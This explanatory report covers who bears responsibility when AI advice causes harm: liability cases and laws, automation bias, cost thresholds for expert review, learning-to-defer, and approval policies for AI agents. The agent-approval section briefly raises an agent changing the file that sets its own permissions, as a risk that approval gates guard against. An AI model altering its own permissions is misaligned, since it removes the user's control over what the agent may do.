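Legislators could give AI systems legal status, as they have done for companies, which can own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Union has not created one. An AI system with its own insurance fund could compensate people it harmed, but the money would still come from whoever financed the fund. A developer could also put very little into the fund and then send injured people to it. Legal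 status for the system would help them only if the developer or deployer remained liable for whatever the fund did not cover.

### Gaps, crumple zones and negligence

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. But when a machine learns from experience, its maker did not write its later behaviour and its operator cannot predict it, so nobody has enough control over it to bear the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility cannot close.

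The gap is smaller for AI advice than his argument suggests. A software company cannot predict which tax answer will be wrong, but it can find out that, say, 3% of its answers are. It can then warn users, add a check or withdraw the feature. Someone who chooses badly among these options had both knowledge and control. A gap remains when no reasonable test would have revealed the error, or when several parties each made a small mistake that would have been harmless alone. The injured person can still receive compensation in those cases, because liability does not always require blame.

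Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was more concerned that the wrong person would be blamed. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system, even though the operator had little control over it. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the criticism was directed at the people at the controls.

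Matthias and Elish may both be right about the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, it tends to fall on the person who signed off on the decision. But Elish's accidents are case studies, so they cannot show how often this happens, and some blamed operators deserve it. To judge whether a reviewer deserves blame, an investigator can ask whether they had the time, information and authority to catch the error. A reviewer who had the contract on the desk and a free hour has a poor excuse for not reading it. But if the reviewer had only forty seconds per case, that is a good excuse, and the investigator should turn to whoever set the pace.

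In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed preventing such gaps by keeping systems under meaningful human control, which has two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

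In the Utah pilot, renewal software would fail the tracking condition if it recommended a drug despite a symptom that would make any doctor stop. It would fail the tracing condition if the doctors who signed did not understand its weaknesses and nobody else answered for those weaknesses. Organisations can easily fake tracing by putting a name on a form, so an auditor should ask what the named person knows. Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. An accounting-software company may want short, confident answers that reduce calls to its helpdesk, while its customers want to hear about exceptions. The company could build a system that responds perfectly to the company's reasons but serves its customers badly.

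Jovchevski and colleagues examine what the person who accepted the advice did wrong. They define weak automation bias as following automated output without consulting accessible evidence against it. They compare this to negligence, because the person failed to take the care the situation demanded. Strong automation bias means following the output after considering contrary evidence. They see this as deference, in which the person treats the system as more credible than their own judgement simply because the answer came from the system. The shop owner shows weak bias if she never opens the contract, and strong bias if she reads "minimum term" and sends the notice anyway.

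This distinction would help an investigator because the remedies differ. A reviewer who never opens the evidence may need more time or a rule that requires reading it. For a reviewer who reads the evidence but defers to the AI, Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that make people reflect before they accept a recommendation.

Jovchevski and colleagues also limit what counts as automation bias. They consider evidence accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could obtain it with reasonable effort and recognise that it contradicts the system's output. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths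 were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias. On this view, responsibility moves up from the analysts to whoever designed the process.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that having little confidence in one's own answer doesn't always excuse following an AI system. They are replying to the objection that strong bias may hardly exist, because people who drop their own answer may have had little confidence in it, and following a system with a good record could then be rational. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with such incomes, but follows it because it has usually been accurate. The officer's doubts about their own judgment don't excuse the decision, because they had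 a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

The reply depends on that specific reason, because without it the officer might do well to defer to a system that is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot verify. How much blame the reviewer deserves should therefore depend on what they knew about the system's weaknesses, and it is usually the developer or deployer who could have told them.

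The experimental evidence for strong bias is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 38 cases in Rosbach's pathology experiment where an expert's first answer was right and the second was wrong. But the experts gave their first answers at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them, so they were not necessarily overriding a judgement they still held. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a trust game, which gives more direct evidence. Participants looked at another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when AI advice encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

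### How three laws divide the burden

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

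In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over misleading information from the airline's chatbot. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

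Rivers also made the company responsible for checking the information. Air Canada had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, so Moffatt's reliance was reasonable even though the right answer was one click away. This reasoning fits a company describing its own policy, but it fits less well when a shop owner asks a general chatbot about another company's contract, since the chatbot's provider did not write the contract and the owner has a copy.

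Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from existing liability for pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also made the case easier to decide by giving no information about the kind of chatbot it used and by relying on contract terms without filing a copy. A company that produced a clear disclaimer might do better.

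The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets out how courts assign liability for AI-assisted decisions in lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination laws. A court must divide fault between deployer and developer according to how much each contributed to the violation, and a deployer cannot use the AI system's involvement as a defence. The law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

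Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the employer and 30% to the developer of its screening software. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant collects $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full amount from the employer. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Colorado's change as a move from joint and several liability to comparative fault, but the statute keeps joint and several liability wherever existing law already permits it.

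The developer owes a share of the loss only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. An employer that buys a tool for scheduling interviews and uses it to rank applicants may therefore bear the whole loss. Developers must also give deployers a statement of intended and known harmful uses, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. These documents will probably become evidence about relative fault. A deployer that ignored a warning will find it hard to blame the developer.

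Colorado's law also voids any indemnity clause, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses, if it would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Otherwise, a large software vendor could require every small customer to pay for discrimination caused by the vendor's own product. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's summary describes the ban as covering any violation of the new law, which is broader than the statute's wording. The parties may still buy insurance and divide other losses by contract. A developer that met its documentation duties can also keep an indemnity against uses it never intended.

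The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act creates no new right to sue, so people who suffer discrimination will sue under existing laws. The state attorney general enforces the act's other requirements, including the right to ask for human review of an unfavourable decision. The rules were still in draft in October 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

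Under the European Union's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm, and the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product. The rules cover products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date of 9 December would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, so a correction in May 2026 changed it.

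Under the Directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If defective diagnostic software misses a tumour and the radiologist who should have caught the error misses it too, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital, but a contract cannot limit the patient's claim. The patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court will presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required. An organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer.

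The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the text sent for signature, does not cover many losses from bad advice. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property used exclusively for work and data used professionally are excluded. One of the explanatory recitals treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but adds that information, such as e-books, is not a product. Another excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the recitals do not settle whether the chatbot is defective software, as the patient's lawyer will argue, or the dose is mere information, as the developer's lawyer may argue.

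### Named authors at a computer science conference

An institution can assign responsibility for AI-assisted work before any harm occurs. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that let both authors and reviewers use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says it changed the rules because AI now makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, each needs a video of an author explaining the work, and nobody may submit more than five.

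The video tests the knowledge condition, because an author who cannot explain a proof has little claim to have checked it. Public names give authors a reason to care about errors before reviewers see the paper, and the limit of five makes it more plausible that they had time to read what they submitted. But an author can rehearse a script, and a fluent explanation doesn't prove that a theorem is true. The rules also did not keep submissions down. The previous two conferences each drew about 800, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. A hospital or bank could similarly ask whoever signs an AI-assisted decision to explain it aloud to a colleague without looking at the AI's text.

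### Wrong tax advice from accounting software

Suppose a bakery owner in an EU country buys a €40,000 car for the business. Her accounting software includes an AI feature, built on another company's model, that answers tax questions. She asks whether she can deduct the full price this year, and the reply is yes. But businesses in her country must spread the cost of a car over five years, so she may deduct only €8,000 that year. Her accountant prepares the tax return from the figures in the software, and she signs it. Two years later, the tax office finds the mistake. At a tax rate of 25%, she has underpaid by €8,000 for that year, and the office adds an €800 penalty and €500 in interest.

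| Party | Could it have prevented the error? | Did it know the stakes? | Did it profit? | Did it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (user and arbiter) | Yes, by asking the accountant or reading the official guidance | Yes | Only from a tax saving she later lost | Yes |
| Accountant (domain expert) | Yes, by questioning a €40,000 deduction for a car | Yes, if the entry was visible | Yes, from the fee | Prepared the return but did not sign it |
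| Software company (deployer) | Yes, by testing common tax questions and linking replies to the official rule | In general, since it sells to people who file tax returns | Yes, from subscriptions | No |
| Model company (developer) | Partly, by making the model more accurate | Barely | Yes, from usage fees | No |

The owner signed the return, so the tax office pursues her and she pays first. If nobody else is held responsible, she has become a moral crumple zone. She could have checked the AI's reply, but the accountant could have caught the error more easily, since a professional should notice an unusually large deduction. The accountant's blame depends on what they agreed. An accountant hired to review the return was probably negligent, while one hired only to copy figures into a form has a better defence.

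The accountant's state of mind matters too. Preparing the return without looking at the entry would show weak automation bias, while noticing the €40,000, thinking it odd and leaving it because it came from the software would show the strong form.

The software company's share of the responsibility depends heavily on its advertising. If it sold the feature as a way to get tax questions answered, it invited the reliance that caused the loss, and a small-print warning does little to reduce its moral responsibility. The model company is less responsible, unless it knew the model often got tax questions wrong and did not tell the software company.

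The owner's loss is smaller than her tax bill. Rivers based Moffatt's compensation on the position Moffatt would have been in without the misleading statement. The owner would have owed the €8,000 even without the wrong reply, and she can still claim the remaining deductions in later years. Her clearest loss is the €1,300 in penalty and interest. She may have lost more if she bought the car only because of the supposed deduction.

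The new statutes would not help her recover it. The EU Directive does not cover purely financial losses like hers, and Colorado's fault rules cover only discrimination, so they would not help her even if she lived there. She would have to rely on her contracts with the accountant and the software company, or on a negligence claim. She could argue by analogy with *Moffatt*, but Air Canada had misdescribed its own policy, while the software company misdescribed the state's. A court might expect her to have checked official guidance before claiming €40,000.

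### Duties to write down before the decision

The bakery's difficulties arose partly because the owner and the accountant had not agreed who would check the car. The owner thought the accountant would do it, and the accountant thought the owner had already asked someone. A short written list of who was responsible for what, made before anyone relied on the advice, would have exposed the misunderstanding.

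| Party | Duty | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| User or other arbiter | Give the AI adviser and the expert the relevant facts, open the primary source for any claim the decision depends on, and make the final choice | The source consulted and the reason for the choice |
| Domain expert | Agree which items to review, judge them from the underlying documents, and refuse questions outside their competence | The items reviewed and any objection |
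| Deployer | Measure errors on its own cases, give reviewers enough time and authority, and name someone who can switch the system off | Error rates, workloads and the system version in use |
| Developer | Disclose intended uses and known weaknesses, and announce changes that could affect the advice | Test results and notices of changes |
| AI adviser | State uncertainty, show sources and say when the user needs an expert | The full reply, with the deployer named as answerable if it falls short |

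Each duty should belong to a named person rather than a group such as "the finance team", because a group cannot explain afterwards what it looked at. That person should be able to decline the duty. A reviewer who lacks the time, documents or authority to do the check should say so in writing, and whoever insists on going ahead should sign for the decision.

Colorado's law requires developers and deployers to keep relevant records for at least three years, which is a sensible minimum for other organisations too. In the bakery's case, the tax office took two years to find the mistake, and few people would remember a conversation about a car after that long.

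The bakery's agreement could fit in an email. The owner may use the AI feature to ask how to record ordinary expenses. For anything the business will deduct over several years, she sends the accountant the invoice and the AI's reply before the return is prepared, and the accountant answers in writing. The software company is not party to the email, so the owner should also save its description of what the feature can do.

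## Calculating when expert review is worth its cost

Under the bakery owner's agreement, some questions go to her accountant and the rest go to the AI feature. Which questions should go to the accountant depends on what a review costs and how much loss it is likely to prevent.

Suppose a small publisher asks an AI adviser whether a licence it bought years ago allows it to print a photograph on a book cover, and the adviser says yes. If the answer is wrong, the publisher will have to pulp every copy and reprint the book. A copyright lawyer would review the answer for $300. The lawyer might catch a mistake, but might also reject a correct answer, and the publisher would then spend $5,000 on a new photograph it did not need.

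### The threshold loss

The calculation uses six quantities:

- p, the chance that the advice is wrong
- L, the loss from acting on wrong advice
- d, the reviewer's catch rate
- f, the reviewer's false overrides as a share of correct answers
- K, the loss from a false override
- c, the cost of the review, including any delay

If the publisher acts on the advice without a review, its expected loss (the average over many similar decisions) is p·L. With a review, it still suffers the errors that the lawyer misses, and it adds the lawyer's own mistakes and the fee:

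p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·K + c

The review pays when this sum is smaller than p·L, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

The left side is the loss that the lawyer can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what the review costs in fees and false overrides. Dividing both sides by p·d gives the threshold loss, the size of possible loss above which a review is worth its cost:

threshold loss = (c + (1 − p)·f·K) / (p·d)

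Suppose the advice is wrong 4% of the time, and the lawyer catches 70% of wrong answers and overrides 5% of correct ones. If each false override costs $5,000, the expected cost of false overrides is 0.96 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $240. Adding the $300 fee makes $540. Dividing by 0.04 × 0.70 shows that review is worth its cost when a wrong answer would lose the publisher more than about $19,300. If each copy costs $4 to replace, the publisher should hire the lawyer for a print run of more than about 4,800 copies.

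If the lawyer catches only 35% of wrong answers, the threshold doubles to about $38,600. The calculation then supports fewer reviews, because each one prevents half as much loss for the same fee. Ordering fewer reviews doesn't make anyone safer, since decisions with $25,000 at stake now go ahead unreviewed and the larger ones get a worse review. To become safer, the organisation has to find a better reviewer or reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer. The 70% catch rate in this example may be optimistic, since even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment fell well short of it.

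Even a free review can do harm. Suppose the lawyer charges nothing and a false override costs as much as an uncaught error. The review then helps only if p·d is greater than (1 − p)·f. For the same lawyer, this means the advice must be wrong more than 6.7% of the time. If it were wrong 4% of the time, the lawyer would introduce more errors than they corrected. The review is worth buying in the publisher's case because pulping a large print run costs far more than a new photograph.

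### Cheap checks come first

Before paying a lawyer, the publisher can read the licence. Suppose this takes an employee twenty minutes, costs $20, and exposes enough wrong answers to cut the chance of error from 4% to 1.5%. With the catch rate back at 70%, the loss at which hiring the lawyer becomes worthwhile rises to about $52,000, because the lawyer charges the same fee, makes slightly more false overrides, and has fewer errors left to find.

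The table gives the publisher's total expected cost for three print runs, again at $4 a copy. It assumes that the employee never mistakes a good licence for a bad one.

| Possible loss | No check | Lawyer only | Read the licence only | Read the licence, then hire the lawyer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $8,000 (2,000 copies) | $320 | $636 | $140 | $602 |
| $40,000 (10,000 copies) | $1,600 | $1,020 | $620 | $746 |
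| $120,000 (30,000 copies) | $4,800 | $1,980 | $1,820 | $1,106 |

Reading the licence is worthwhile for all three print runs, and for the middle one it makes the lawyer unnecessary. Going straight to the lawyer would let through slightly fewer errors than only reading the licence (1.2% of answers against 1.5%), but the total expected cost would be higher for all three print runs.

The lawyer's catch rate may change after the first check, because the employee has removed the obvious mistakes. If the remaining mistakes are so obscure that the lawyer catches only half, the threshold rises to about $73,000. If they are the kind lawyers are good at catching, such as relying on a clearly worded permission that a later court ruling has narrowed, the lawyer might catch 90%, and the threshold would be about $40,500. An organisation should therefore measure the catch rate on cases that have already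 passed the first check.

### Where the rule comes from

C. K. Chow studied the same choice for machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine can guess at a smudged digit, or reject it and leave it to someone else. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for rejecting and shows how the error rate depends on how often the machine rejects. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule as rejecting when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of a rejection.

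Chow's rule is the publisher's inequality with a perfect reviewer. If d is 100% and f is zero, a review pays whenever p·L is greater than c. For a print run with $40,000 at stake, the publisher would hire a perfect lawyer at $300 if the advice had more than a 0.75% chance of being wrong. With the imperfect lawyer, solving the inequality for p gives a higher break-even chance:

break-even p = (c + f·K) / (d·L + f·K)

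For the same print run, that comes to about 1.9%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only when the estimated probabilities are accurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. An adviser that is overconfident about photographs but not about text would need a stricter threshold for photographs.

Doctors have a similar rule for diagnostic tests. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Without running the test, the doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one (the testing threshold) and treat above the higher one (the test-treatment threshold). The test is worth its risks only between the two, where its result can change what the doctor does.

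For example, suppose treatment benefits a sick patient by 90 points and harms a healthy one by 10. The test detects 80% of sick patients, wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones and carries a risk equivalent to losing 1 point. The doctor should test patients whose probability of disease is between about 3% and 30%. The lower limit comes from the publisher's inequality, with the test replacing the lawyer and needless treatment replacing a false override.

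The upper limit also applies to AI advice. If an AI adviser is wrong often enough about a kind of question, paying an expert to review its answer makes little sense. The arbiter should instead ask the expert the original question without showing the AI's answer, which also keeps the expert from anchoring on it.

### Letting software choose which cases a person sees

The publisher's calculation uses one value of p for every question of a certain kind. Methods called learning to defer instead estimate the chance of error for each case and send some cases to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020.

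Training a model to defer to an expert requires past cases with known correct answers and a record of how the expert answered each one. The model scores every possible answer, as well as the option "defer". During training, it learns to raise the score of the correct answer in every case, and to raise the score of "defer" in cases where the expert was right. In use, it picks the option with the highest score. If training goes well, it defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

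If a model is 70% sure of its reading of a chest X-ray, it should defer to a radiologist who reads 85% of such images correctly, but not to one who reads 60% correctly. Chow's rule with a fixed cost of rejection would give the same result in both cases because it depends only on the model's confidence. But in its standard form, this comparison between model and expert leaves out the expert's fee. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) includes one by defining the cost of deferring as the error in the expert's answer plus a consultation fee, which can vary by expert and by case.

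The standard method also assumes that the expert is equally good all day, a weakness Mou and colleagues address. They cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their method lets the "defer" score depend on the time and on whether the expert's recent answers were right, so the method sends fewer cases to an expert who is tiring and more to one who has recovered.

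In the main test, the system sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with a simulated expert whose accuracy rose and fell like a real annotator's. When the expert was modeled on the annotator with the sharpest decline, the system's accuracy was 93.7% with the new method, compared with 90.4% with the standard one. The gains for two other annotators were about 2 percentage points and 1 percentage point. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

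Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A manager could get some of the same benefit without software by scheduling difficult reviews for the hours when reviewers do best. The method also improved results on chest X-rays, but that test used a simulated radiologist whose fatigue the researchers had exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. Mou and colleagues say the method needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use. They also warn that an employer could use the records of an expert's accuracy to monitor staff.

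The choice of cases sent to reviewers can make them less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that learning-to-defer methods send people disproportionately many cases of the kind that was rare in the training data. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the software deferred 10% of all cases, it deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

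They then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People who saw an even mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly. When nine in ten images were smooth, this fell to 62%, even though all the smooth images came from the same pool. People did worse on the common kind, whereas research on airport screening and similar tasks would predict trouble with the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Their evidence for this is exploratory, and the participants were not astronomers.

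The values of d and f in the threshold calculation therefore depend on which cases the reviewer receives. An organisation that measures its reviewers on a random sample but then sends them only doubtful cases may be using the wrong figures. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven. This costs almost nothing, but they did not test whether it helps.

### Estimating how often the advice is wrong

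Few users know how often an AI adviser is wrong about their kind of question. The most direct way to find out is to check a sample of past answers. If the publisher compares 100 answers about licences with the licences themselves and finds four wrong, its best estimate of p is 4%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 9.9%, so the threshold loss could be anywhere from $7,600 to $71,000.

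Even this wide interval is useful, because the publisher only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even chance for the decision at hand. For the 30,000-copy print run, the break-even chance is about 0.7%, which is below the whole interval, so the lawyer is worth hiring. For the 2,000-copy run, it is about 9.4%, close to the top of the interval, so the lawyer almost certainly isn't worth hiring. Only the 10,000-copy run, at 1.9%, leaves some doubt, so in that case it makes sense to check more answers or read the licence.

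As a rule of thumb, if all n answers in a sample are correct, the error rate p could still be as high as 3/n. After a hundred correct answers, p could therefore still be 3%, which is high enough to justify hiring a lawyer for the 10,000-copy run.

A user with no checked answers can still estimate a minimum for p by asking the adviser each question twice, in different words. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If this happens with 6 of 100 questions, at least 6 of the 200 answers are wrong, so p is at least 3%. The true value may be higher, because the adviser can make the same mistake both times.

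Published benchmarks can provide a rough starting figure for a model's accuracy, but it depends on what the benchmark counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in 136 groups of four closely related versions, and the same five models averaged 86% on a stricter score that requires correct answers to all four versions on repeated attempts.

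*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model gets credit for a group only if all 16 answers are correct, four for each of four versions. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get credit for only about 61% of groups. The actual figure is 86%, so the errors cluster. The models get most groups right every time and fail repeatedly on a few.

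The choice of p should account for how errors cluster. An average error rate of 3% may combine questions that the adviser almost never gets wrong with others that it gets wrong a third of the time. Reviewing every answer would waste money on the easy questions, and reviewing none would let through most of the errors on the hard ones. In this benchmark, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. A company that asks about both contracts and floor plans should estimate p separately for each.

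The benchmark's percentages should not go straight into the formula. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the questions are harder for AI than randomly selected easy ones, but much simpler than most questions about copyright or tax. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores.

### When expected cost is not enough

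The threshold loss treats every harm as a sum of money that the decision-maker can pay and then recover from, which doesn't fit some losses. If a wrong dose kills a patient, no payment can reverse the death, and people disagree about what figure to enter for L. Reversibility also changes the size of ordinary losses. A company that can undo a mistaken price change the next morning loses a day's margin, while one that has signed a five-year contract at that price loses five years' worth. When a serious harm is irreversible, the arbiter should ask for a review even if the calculation comes out slightly against it.

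The loss from a wrong decision may also fall on someone other than the person who decides. Suppose an employer's AI adviser wrongly recommends rejecting a qualified applicant. The employer finds someone else within a week and loses $500, while the applicant misses out on $25,000 in higher pay. An employer that counts only its own loss won't pay $300 for a review, because $500 is far below the $19,300 threshold, but the combined loss of $25,500 is above it. The combined figure also doesn't reflect that the applicant never agreed to the risk. Some laws require human review of such decisions regardless of the calculation.

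A small error can become expensive when an organisation repeats it. Suppose a phone company uses an AI adviser to draft a letter about late fees, and a mistake would oblige the company to refund each customer $40. Paying a lawyer $300 to check one such letter would not be worthwhile. But if the company sends the same text to 10,000 customers, the possible loss is $400,000. Using the publisher's figures, one review of the text would prevent an expected loss of $11,200 at a cost of $540. The company should have someone review the template before it goes out, because checking a sample afterwards would reveal a mistake only after every customer had received it.

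Expected cost is also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the decision-maker. A 4% chance of losing $500,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $20,000. A firm with $100,000 in the bank could survive losing $20,000, but losing $500,000 would bankrupt it. If the firm took 20 such risks in a year, it would have about a 56% chance of bankruptcy. Sending every decision to a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would lower that chance only to about 21%. Such a firm should also limit how much it could lose, for example by buying insurance or by printing 2,000 copies before it commits to 100,000.

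### Which actions an agent should hold for approval

The question of whether review is worthwhile arises many times a day when AI agents buy, send or delete things on a user's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends setting approval points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Yet *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 systems it examined ask the user to approve each command or call to an outside service.

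The threshold formula shows why that is too much. Suppose reading an approval request takes a minute of the user's time, worth $1, and ignore false overrides. If the chance of a mistake (p) is 4% and the chance that the user catches it (d) is 70%, a request is worth making only if the mistake would cost more than about $36. A mistaken order for printer paper that the user can return would cost less than that. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that needless requests also cause approval fatigue. If fatigue halves the catch rate, the threshold doubles to about $71.

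An agent that weighs only cost could still delete a folder of family photographs because nobody would pay $36 for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead has the agent stop and ask if any one of three conditions is met: its estimated chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. So an agent that is 99.9% sure of success must still ask before it deletes something permanently, which also protects the user if that estimate is wrong.

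*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working policy of this kind for agents that help scientists run computations. The agents may read anything relevant and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because they could otherwise change the file that sets their own permissions. They also need approval to submit a computing job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands, except at the "autopilot" level, which has no confirmations.

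The table applies the same approach to an ordinary user's agent.

| Action | The agent may proceed | The agent should wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Refundable purchases from a known seller, within a monthly limit | New payees, subscriptions, non-refundable purchases and anything over the limit |
| Send | Drafts, and messages to the user | Messages that make a promise, give legal notice or disclose private information |
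| Delete | Moving files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | Permanent deletion, and any change to backups |
| Change settings | Display preferences and similar options | Passwords, access rights and the agent's own permissions |

Spending limits should cover the monthly total as well as each purchase. Otherwise, an agent that misunderstands an instruction could place a hundred $30 orders without asking for approval. The same applies to messages, since a harmless reminder becomes a problem if the agent sends it to every customer.

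Some of the actions in the right-hand column can move to the left if the designer makes them reversible. An email program that waits ten minutes before sending gives the user time to stop a message, and a hotel booking with free cancellation is safer to delegate than a cheaper one without it. Making an action reversible is often a better use of money than adding another approval request, because it also helps when the user approves something by mistake.

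If the user doesn't answer a request, the agent should not treat silence as consent. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for company systems in which an action that needs approval, such as a large payment or permanently blocking a bank account, either stops or stays on hold if no one answers in time. For urgent matters, the user can name a second person who may approve.

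An approval should also cover exactly what the agent is about to do. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an agent may carry out a later version of an action than the one a person approved. For example, a user might approve a $240 flight, but the fare could rise to $410 before the agent pays. The approval request should show the final amount, the recipient and the full text of any message, and the approval should lapse if any of these changes.

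The Singapore Consensus would let organisations relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That is reasonable for the kind of action the agent has a record of doing well. An agent that has ordered office supplies correctly a hundred times could still have a 3% error rate on such orders, and its record is very weak evidence of how often it would get a legal notice wrong.

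## Decisions for which laws and company terms require human review

For some decisions, a law or a contract requires human review even when the threshold loss suggests that it isn't worth paying for. These requirements differ, so a procedure that satisfies one rule can break another. European data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone. The EU's AI Act requires trained people to oversee certain systems, but they rarely have to approve each output. Colorado's new law entitles people to a human review if they ask for one after a refusal.

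### Decisions that software may not take alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

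An organisation may let software decide only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

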